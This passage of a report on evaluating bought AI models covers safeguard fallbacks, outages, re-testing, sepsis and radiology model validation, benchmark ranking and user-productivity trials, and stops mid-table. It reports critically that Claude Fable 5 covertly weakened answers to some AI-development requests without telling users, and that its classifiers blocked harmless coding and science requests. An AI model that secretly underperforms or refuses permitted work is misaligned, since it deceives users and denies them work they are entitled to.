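A vendor may also switch models openly, for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the Fable line on 9 June, described classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for possible misuse. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable. This fallback was automatic only in Anthropic's own apps.

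Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average over all customers doesn't help a particular buyer much. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks.

On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI measured 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it. The fallback can only help on questions that the safeguards blocked, so apart from chance differences between runs, the 37.6-point gap means the safeguards blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, which contains far less science, the two scores were almost the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%.

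The 93.18% is the relevant score for a company whose staff ask science questions in Anthropic's apps, although a good part of that score comes from Opus 4.8's answers. If a company has connected its own software without a fallback, the 55.56% matters more, because a refusal leaves it with no answer. Neither score measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science. The insurer can ignore both and count refusals on a sample of its own letters, which should include a few about chemical spills and hacked accounts.

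On long tasks, the switch can happen halfway through. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The tasks in the two groups differed, so the switch may not explain the whole gap. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log, so a buyer who reads only the answers would not know which model wrote them.

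*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that one safeguard deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without any sign to the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Few buyers would have been harmed, but an ordinary test would have been very unlikely to find a fault that rare.

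### One name, several products

Fable 5 changed repeatedly in its first two months while keeping its name. The later entries in this table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What changed for Fable 5 customers |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch; Opus 4.8 answers most biology and chemistry requests |
| 10 June | Anthropic says it will make the hidden limits visible |
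| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model for everyone |
| 1 July | The model returns with a new classifier that blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests |
| 7 August | A new biology classifier cuts biology fallbacks by about 85%; Opus 5 now answers the requests it flags |

A hospital that tested Fable 5 in June and rejected it might have accepted it in August, and a software company could have had the opposite experience in July. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a short news item, reports that the model scored about 10 points lower on one benchmark after its return than in June. Scores fell most on tasks that involve monitoring running software and held up better on integration tasks. This evidence is thin, but one would expect a filter that reacts to the subject of a request to lower scores unevenly.

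Anthropic has kept both the safeguards and the fallback in the current version, Fable 5.2. A buyer testing it should record which model wrote each answer, count refusals separately from wrong answers, and use the same fallback setting in the test as in daily use.

### Suspensions, retirements and faults

The suspension in June came almost without warning. US export controls had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, had a script calling Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. One call returned a friendly greeting, and the next returned an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

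Planned retirements have the same effect but come with notice. Claude Marketplaces (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 would stop accepting requests on 15 June 2026 and return errors from then on, with no automatic switch to a newer model. Their full names include a date in May 2025, so a buyer who adopted one at release got about a year's use from its acceptance test.

A buyer that depends on a model should therefore have a second one that has already passed the buyer's test. The insurer doesn't have one, because Larch failed. If Rowan became unavailable one evening, the handlers would have to go back to sorting the letters themselves the next morning, with 80% right.

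Faults in the systems that serve a model can also make its answers worse. In August 2025, Claude users began to complain about poor answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. The company took too long to notice the problem. It denied that it ever reduces quality because of heavy demand.

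The faults came and went, so a buyer who tested the model on a single day could have missed them. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's notice that one bug affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August. A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

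Those models are gone, but the problem isn't limited to them. Goldman mentions a wave of complaints in early 2026, after Anthropic quietly made changes to Claude Code that developers said made it worse. Those changes were to the harness, so staying on the same model version would not have protected anyone.

### A routine for re-testing

A buyer can catch many of these changes by running the same cases on a schedule. Suppose the insurer sets aside 300 of its 1,000 test letters and runs them through Rowan several times in the first week. Rowan gets 228 right every time and 42 wrong every time. It has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 30 right on any run. On average, it gets 243 right, or 81%.

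Since the letters stay the same, only the 30 unsteady ones change the total from week to week. The total's standard deviation, the usual measure of chance variation, is √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.7 letters. With 300 new letters each week it would be about 6.8, so a fixed set makes a small decline much easier to see.

The insurer might set its alarm limit at 237 right answers, six below the average. Chance alone would produce a result that low in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. The insurer can reduce false alarms to about one in 40 years by rerunning the letters the same day and contacting the vendor only if the second result is also 237 or lower. A true fall of 5 points would almost always set off the alarm, but a fall of 2 points would do so in only about a third of weeks, so the insurer might need about three weeks to notice it.

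This routine would have caught the 2025 bugs only at their worst. If the insurer had run its letters during the bad hour on 31 August, the fault would have affected about 48 of them. If it had spoiled half of those answers, the insurer would have lost about 19 correct ones, far more than the alarm limit. In a week when the fault affected 1% of requests, it would have reached only three letters, and the total would have looked normal.

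Catching rare faults requires checking live traffic. A program can confirm that every answer names one of the insurer's twelve teams. With 2,000 letters a day, a fault that garbles 1% of answers produces 20 invalid answers a day instead of almost none. The program can also count refusals, cut-off answers and fallbacks. It can't catch an answer that names a plausible but wrong team, so the handlers still need an easy way to report misrouted letters.

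When the alarm goes off, the insurer has to find out what changed. The two-sample test helps because it can compare today's answers with earlier ones from the same endpoint. On the day Rowan passed, the insurer could have stored ten answers to each of 25 prompts. If today's answers differ clearly from those, the model or the service has probably changed, and the insurer can take the evidence to the vendor. If they don't, someone may have edited the insurer's own prompt or software.

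Some changes call for the whole acceptance test again, with the original pass rule, even if the weekly score looks fine:

- a new version of the model
- a new host or endpoint
- a change to the safeguards or the fallback model
- a change to the harness, including the prompt

The insurer should test the new version while the old one is still available, so it can run both on the same letters and keep using the old one for a while if the new one fails. This is much easier to plan if the contract obliges the vendor to announce changes. The insurer should also check how long the vendor keeps the letters it receives. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the private questions for 30 days.

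The fixed letters won't reflect changes in the insurer's post, so each month the insurer should also draw a fresh sample of perhaps 200 recent letters and have two handlers agree on the right team for each. Chance can easily move a score on 200 letters by 3 points, so a small dip means little. If the score on the fresh letters falls clearly while the fixed score holds, the post has probably changed. Perhaps the insurer has started selling pet insurance, or a flood has brought in hundreds of letters that each mention two policies. If both scores fall, the model or its setup is the likelier cause. If only the fixed score falls, the stored answers may be out of date, perhaps because the insurer merged two teams and updated the prompt but forgot to correct the answer key.

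## How well do benchmark scores predict performance on a buyer's own tasks?

A vendor's score is only a rough guide to how a model will do on a buyer's own work. Medical models usually score a little lower on a new hospital's patients than on their developers' data, and sometimes much lower. The evidence on language models is thinner. In one comparison, a public benchmark was about as accurate as a coin toss at predicting which of two models would do better on routine office tasks. In the insurer's example, the gap to measure is between S, the score on the public benchmark, and T, the score on the insurer's own letters.

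Hospitals have the longest record of testing AI they have bought. They rarely repeat the vendor's test first, so their studies usually measure the total difference between R and T.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every few minutes. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its information sheet, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

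The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks people. For a sepsis model, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. For example, if three patients with sepsis scored 9, 5 and 2, and four without it scored 6, 3, 1 and 1, there are 12 pairs to compare. The 9 is higher than all four scores in the second group, the 5 is higher than three of them and the 2 is higher than two. The model ranks 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

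Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they reported an AUROC of 0.63. At the score that triggered an alert there, the stays divided like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
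| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had rechecked patients at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have had to check 109 patients per case. Doctors often recognized sepsis before the model did, and 60% of the patients it missed still got antibiotics in time.

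Some news reports confused the AUROC with a success rate. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* said the model identifies people at risk 63% of the time, but at the setting the hospital used, it identified 33% of them. The model was right for about 80% of all stays, while one that never raised an alert would have been right for about 93%, because most patients don't have sepsis. A buyer who sees a single percentage in a brochure needs to ask which of these measures it is.

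Epic disputed the study. Its spokesperson said that the hospital had chosen a threshold that flags many patients, that the researchers had left out the fine-tuning that should precede live use, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Epic also pointed to a smaller study at a South Carolina health system, where sepsis deaths were 4% lower with its system in use.

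The complaint about the threshold is weak. The AUROC covers every threshold, so choosing a different one would not have raised it. The hospital's threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The argument about the 183 patients is stronger, because they had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. But they were only 7% of the sepsis cases, and the hospital would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each one. The complaint about fine-tuning has the most support, since Epic's next version, which each hospital tunes on its own patients, did much better.

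#### What the two sides counted as sepsis

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic's developers counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers' definition was closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that billing codes give an imprecise definition that means little to hospitals or patients.

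Timing matters just as much. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated the results three times, changing only which of the model's scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
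| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC, 0.47, is slightly worse than guessing. The model's inputs included treatments such as antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria. Part of the drop may instead be because the model has less data on a patient early in a stay. Still, a hospital buys a model like this to learn something its doctors don't know yet, and the last AUROC comes closest to measuring how well it does that.

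#### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), Epic had started work on it in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites.

This time the outside results were about as good as the vendor's, or better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems:

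| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The original model's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new model also seems to depend much less on what doctors have already noticed. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03.

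The AUROC alone does not show a hospital which alert threshold to use or how many false alarms to expect. Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. False alarms were common at every hospital, with three to seven for each correct alert.

The last row of the table matters too. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. A model that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

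Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the old model and 95 used the new one. Only 61% of the US hospitals that use predictive models check accuracy locally, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026), so some of the organisations using the old model may not know how well it works on their patients.

### Medical images

The original sepsis model was a bad case, but smaller drops are normal. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 83 studies of algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. All the studies included external validation, which means testing on data from a place or time other than those the developers used. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that over 80% of the 86 algorithms did worse on the outside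 data and 24% did substantially worse. Yu and colleagues counted a loss of 0.10 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, as substantial.

*Radiology artificial intelligence*, another systematic review, reports that performance fell by 6% on average across 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. Of these studies, 78% reported a drop of 10% or less. The two reviews agree quite well, although the figures in this one look more reassuring. In both, between a fifth and a quarter of the algorithms lost about a tenth or more.

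These were mostly research algorithms rather than products on sale, and many date from 2018 and 2019. Newer ones may show a smaller drop in performance. But all six models in a later review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, also did worse on outside data.

A large drop doesn't always mean that the model is bad. A hospital in Bangkok tried out the winning design from a 2021 competition to check whether tubes and lines are in the right place on chest X-rays. Wongveerasin, Tongdee and Saiviroonporn (2024), in *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness*, report an AUROC of 0.967 on the competition's public images and 0.70 on 303 X-rays from the hospital's own intensive care units. They also had two senior trainee doctors read the same 303 films:

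| AUROC on the hospital's films | Model | First trainee | Second trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tubes | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Central venous lines | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Feeding tubes | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The model had scored 0.978 on feeding tubes in the public images. But the trainees also did badly on the hospital's feeding tubes, so much of the drop in the model's score there probably comes from difficult films or a doubtful answer key, which a single radiologist wrote. Only two feeding tubes and five breathing tubes in the sample were in a clearly abnormal position, so a few different films could have changed the results a lot.

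Part of the drop was also easy to fix. The researchers added a rule that measures how far the tip of the breathing tube is from the point where the windpipe divides, and the AUROC for breathing tubes rose from 0.71 to 0.86, about as good as the trainees. A buyer that had looked only at the 0.70 might have rejected the model, so buyers should have some of their own staff take the same test for comparison.

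### Do public scores at least rank models correctly?

A buyer that doesn't trust the absolute value of public scores might still use them to decide which model to try first. This works only if the models keep roughly the same order on the buyer's own tasks, which few published studies have checked for language models. Bielick and colleagues note that even in healthcare, only 5% of 519 studies of language models used real patient data, and only one study tested administrative work.

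The most detailed comparison comes from Kamiwaza AI. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on routine office work, such as finding facts in text files, adding up figures in spreadsheets and querying databases. The benchmark, KAMI, has 19 question templates. A program fills each template with new random values 30 times, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Most models took the whole test eight times.

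Roig set the results beside scores on the telecom part of τ²-Bench, a public benchmark in which agents use tools to help a phone company's customers. Here are some of the 18 models that took both:

| Model | τ²-Bench Telecom | KAMI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507 | 33% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning off | 32% | 58.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 31% | 58.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 74.6% |
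| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct 2507 | 10% | 69.6% |

Among the 18 models, 148 pairs have different τ²-Bench scores. The model with the higher τ²-Bench score also did better on KAMI in 76 of those pairs, or 51%, which is about what a buyer would get by choosing at random.

The vendor's own comparisons were misleading in the same way. Qwen's developers published results in which the small Qwen3-4B beat the much larger, older Qwen2.5-72B by 55 points on a mathematics competition and by 2.5 points on a test of calling software tools. On KAMI, Qwen3-4B scored 50.5% with reasoning on and 37.8% with it off, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 71.1%.

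This evidence is limited because the models date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small open ones that few buyers would choose today. All 18 did badly on the telecom test, scoring between 10% and 35%, so the test may not have separated them well. KAMI is also a benchmark, built from invented files by a company that would like businesses to adopt it as a standard. When two benchmarks disagree this much, they can't both predict performance on the same buyer's work well, but the disagreement doesn't show which one does.

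Even KAMI's overall score would mislead some buyers. With reasoning off, Qwen3 14B got 1 of 720 spreadsheet questions right. On one of the database tasks, it got all 240 right, while Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 16 points higher overall, got 131. A company whose work was mostly like that database task should have picked Qwen3 14B, despite its lower overall score. Such extreme results also suggest that Qwen3 14B kept making the same mistake on the spreadsheet questions, which a better prompt might have fixed.

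#### Combining many benchmarks

Averaging several benchmarks helps a little. Roig also looked at Artificial Analysis's index, which at the time combined ten of them. The index correctly identified the best and worst models on KAMI, but it ranked Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came near the top on KAMI, second from last. This suggests that buyers can use a public index to remove clearly weak models from a shortlist, but not to rank the others.

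A more ambitious approach is to give more weight to the benchmarks that resemble the buyer's work. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, a paper from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, does this with 452 public benchmarks and 288 models. Hudson assigns each benchmark to one or more of 41 work activities, such as processing information, and then combines the activities into scores for 38 areas of banking. Within an activity, each benchmark has a weight:

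weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Discrimination is high if the ten best recent models still get different scores, coverage is high if many recent models have a score, and recency is high if the newest models do. Models are then compared in pairs on each benchmark. The higher score counts as a win, and a win counts for more on a benchmark with a higher weight.

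This weighting is a sensible way to ignore old tests that every good model passes. For a bank, though, the coverage factor can give too little weight to relevant tests. In Hudson's example, a benchmark with 0.9 for discrimination, 0.2 for coverage and 0.3 for recency has a weight of 0.054, so it hardly counts. A specialised compliance test could easily get a similarly low weight because few vendors report it, however closely it matches the bank's work. Hudson acknowledges this problem.

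A model can also win in the tournament only because its published score came from a better harness. Because Hudson uses only public results, the method can't show whether its rankings hold on the bank's own work. Hudson recommends it for preliminary screening, because a bank can't put hundreds of models through security checks and internal tests. It seems reasonable for that purpose.

Even within one company, the best model can depend on the task. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 14 kinds of work at the software company Atlassian. DeepSeek R1 did about as well as the closed models on reasoning tasks but worse at judging the quality of something, such as a search query, a difference that a single ranking for the whole company would not have shown.

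### Where the gap comes from

When a model does worse on the buyer's tasks than on the benchmark, the buyer needs to know why, because some causes are easy to fix. Contamination may have inflated the public score. The other common causes involve the material, the answer key, the information the model gets and the mix of cases.

The buyer's material may differ from the benchmark's. The Bangkok hospital's patients were sicker than most, with more tubes and wires on each film and more disease in the background. The insurer's customers send photographs of handwritten letters, while the benchmark might contain clean digital documents. The insurer can test whether this difference matters by having someone type out 100 of the letters and running the model on both versions. If the model does much better on the typed ones, the insurer might need better scanning more than a better model.

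The benchmark and the buyer may also disagree about what counts as correct. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, point out that a developer can define sepsis by billing codes, surveillance rules, doctors' notes or treatment, and that each choice produces a different model. The choice also changes the score of a finished model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system and checked it against three standard definitions:

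| Definition of sepsis | Visits that count as sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, for hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three AUROCs. A larger share of alerts was correct under Sepsis-3 than under the definition with the highest AUROC, partly because Sepsis-3 labels more than twice as many patients septic as SEP-1 does.

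The insurer could have the same problem with a letter about a car crash in which someone broke a leg. The benchmark's answer might be "motor", while the insurer wants the injury team to see the letter first. Before relying on it, the insurer can have two handlers check 100 of the benchmark's official answers. If they disagree with 15 of them, a model could lose points on the benchmark for giving the answers the insurer wants.

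Sometimes the model lacks information the staff have. One of Atlassian's tasks is to explain the company's internal acronyms, which no model could work out from general knowledge. A customer may write to the insurer that "the same thing has happened again". A handler can look up the earlier claim, but a model given only the letter has to guess. If the score rises once the insurer adds the customer's file to the prompt, the problem was in the harness. The insurer should also make sure that the handlers who wrote the answer key did not use information the model will never have.

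Case mix, the proportion of easy and hard cases, can change a score even if the model handles every kind of case as well as before. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the patients who did. A hospital that wants alerts only for admitted patients should expect a score closer to 0.75.

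Differences between hospitals fit this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the original model across more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients often look septic even when they aren't. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, although differences in method explain part of the range.

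Case mix can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose 10% of the documents in the insurer's benchmark concern two claims at once, compared with 30% of its own letters. Larch and Rowan might then do as follows:

| Sorted correctly | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about one claim | 90% | 84% |
| Documents about two claims | 50% | 74% |
| Benchmark, with 10% about two claims | 86% | 83% |
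| Insurer's letters, with 30% about two claims | 78% | 81% |

These totals are the S and T from the insurer's original comparison. Larch drops 8 points and loses its lead, although it is as good at each kind of document as it was on the benchmark. The two models would tie if 20% of the letters concerned two claims, so an insurer with a smaller share of those letters would be right to prefer Larch.

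To check for this, the insurer can label the documents in both tests by type and compare the scores for each type. If Larch gets 90% of the single-claim documents right in both, case mix explains the drop, and the insurer can estimate the score for another branch from the mix of letters there. If Larch gets only 82% of the insurer's single-claim letters right, something else is also lowering the score, and the insurer could check the handwriting first.

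## Does a model that passes tests improve the work of the people who use it?

A model can do well on a buyer's own test cases without making the work faster or better. Staff may ignore its good answers, accept its bad ones or spend the time it saves on checking, and a test of outputs alone can't detect any of this. In the insurer's example, the gap to explain is T − U, the model's score working alone minus the score of handlers who use it.

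Researchers rarely measure whether a model improves the work of the people who use it. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 publications and found measures of workflow or process in only 13, although their selection favoured trials and studies of real use.

### How good answers can fail to help

Rowan suggests the right team for 81% of the insurer's letters. Let k be the share of right suggestions that handlers keep, and c the share of wrong suggestions that they correct. The share of letters that reach the right team is then

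U = 0.81k + 0.19c

If handlers keep 98% of the right suggestions and correct 35% of the wrong ones, U is 86%, which is what the insurer measured in its pilot. If they accept everything, U is 81%. If they keep only 90% of the right suggestions and still correct 35% of the wrong ones, U is about 80%, the same as without the tool.

Time savings can almost disappear in the same way. Suppose a handler needs 40 seconds to sort a letter unaided, 30 seconds to check a right suggestion and 80 seconds to deal with a wrong one. The average with Rowan is (0.81 × 30) + (0.19 × 80), or 39.5 seconds, so the tool saves half a second per letter.

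A buyer can use a silent trial, a pilot without a control group or a randomised trial to investigate whether a model improves its users' work. Only the randomised trial gives good evidence of what the model itself changed.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live work but nobody sees its output. The insurer could send Rowan each day's letters for two weeks while the handlers sort them as usual. It would learn whether the model can sort current letters, how often it refuses and how slow it gets on Monday mornings. Old test cases can overstate how well a model will perform. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in which models performed substantially worse on later patients from the same institution.

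A silent trial also keeps the staff's decisions independent of the model. Once doctors act on a model's alerts, treatment may prevent the predicted illness and make a correct alert look like a false alarm. Even in a silent trial, the insurer can't judge the model against its handlers' choices, because those choices are wrong about a fifth of the time. Experienced colleagues would have to grade a random sample.

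But a silent trial provides no information about k or c. It is also a poor test of an agent whose actions change what happens next. If the agent would have asked a customer for more details, nobody finds out what the customer would have replied.

### Pilots and users' opinions

In a pilot without a control group, the buyer learns which staff use the tool, what they use it for and what annoys them, but not what would have happened without it.

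Several UK government departments piloted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, in late 2024 and early 2025. In the largest pilot, with 20,000 civil servants, users reported saving 26 minutes a day. Microsoft advertises this as nearly two weeks a year per person. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) points out that the figure relied on self-reports and the study had no formal comparison group.

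The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) uses a more careful method. Licence holders were asked to keep a diary for a week and estimate how long each task would have taken without Copilot, but only 32% returned one. If someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time as lost. Users reported small time savings on most kinds of task, though scheduling and making images took longer. Although 72% of users were satisfied, the department found no evidence that the savings had raised productivity.

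DWP added a comparison group to its own trial. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 other staff, and adjusted for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is better evidence than the 26-minute estimate, but staff had volunteered for Copilot or been nominated by colleagues, nobody had measured their work beforehand, and all the outcomes were self-reported. Nineteen minutes is about 4% of a working day, and optimism could easily account for a difference that small. Copilot has also changed since the trial.

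Users can also disagree with experts about the same system. NIST collected both kinds of judgement in the pilot of ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe tests of seven applications from five organisations, which had to discuss TV series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. Some testers used the applications normally and others attacked them, trying to make them break their rules. The testers then filled in questionnaires, while expert annotators assessed the conversations. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, where 10 is the highest risk:

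| Application and type of test | Testers' score | Annotators' score |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planner, normal use | 1.67 | 3.06 |
| Trip planner, attacks | 2.24 | 3.52 |
| TV guide, normal use | 5.00 | 3.58 |
| TV guide, attacks | 3.34 | 3.75 |
| Meal planner, normal use | 2.03 | 3.56 |
| Meal planner, attacks | 3.05 | 3.74 |

The annotators saw more risk in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the TV guide in normal use, which testers gave middling marks for helpfulness and completeness, although they reported no spoilers. Part of the disagreement must come from the two groups answering different questions, and Ho and colleagues note that only 19 people did the normal-use testing. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for planning similar evaluations. The insurer could copy the basic idea cheaply by asking handlers whether Rowan is pleasant to use and having experienced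 colleagues check where the letters went.

### The Colorado trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so any other differences between the groups should be due to luck. The Colorado benefits trial shows how much randomisation can matter. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*) built a tool for staff who decide unemployment claims. It drafts follow-up questions to the claimant or the employer when it isn't clear why someone left a job.

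Eight adjudicators alternated between weeks with and without the tool, and were randomly assigned to start with or without it. Each of 200 past claims went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and the trial produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

The tool cut the average drafting time by 4 seconds, which is well within chance. Adjudicators who used it asked slightly more questions, 4.3 instead of 3.8, but reviewers showed no clear preference for their drafts. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved time. The adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged in 22% of cases. Reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the model's own, but on complex claims the editing took up the time the model had saved.

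The tool would have looked much better without a control group. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions Colorado had originally sent in 54% of cases, and preferred the originals in 31%. But they also preferred what the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators were volunteers who may have been better than average, they had no backlog, and people often take more care when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect).

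The insurer's pilot has the same weakness, because it compares the 86% that handlers reached using Rowan with their past record of 80%. If handlers without Rowan would have reached 84% during the pilot because their managers were watching, Rowan added 2 points rather than 6. The handlers would also have met the insurer's 83% pass rule without Rowan.

Ho and colleagues conclude from the Colorado case that user satisfaction is necessary but not enough to justify a purchase. That seems right, because a tool that makes a tedious job more pleasant has some value, but it should also make the work faster if that is what the agency paid for.

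The trial leaves open whether such tools can work. With only eight adjudicators, it could have missed a modest saving. Because the claims were old, nobody could tell whether better questions led to quicker or fairer decisions. The tool used a small version of Llama 3, a model from 2024, and a current model's drafts might need less editing. The reviewers strongly preferred the AI-assisted drafts of two adjudicators who said the tool often found topics they would have missed. Two people are far too few to rely on, but an agency could reasonably run the next trial with new staff.

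### Developers who thought they were faster

People can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers recorded their own times, but these revealed the slowdown only when compared with times for similar tasks done without AI.

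The tools in that trial are long out of date. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the models had improved so much within months that a slowdown had become much harder to believe. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time per task:

| | Change with AI | Confidence interval |
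|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
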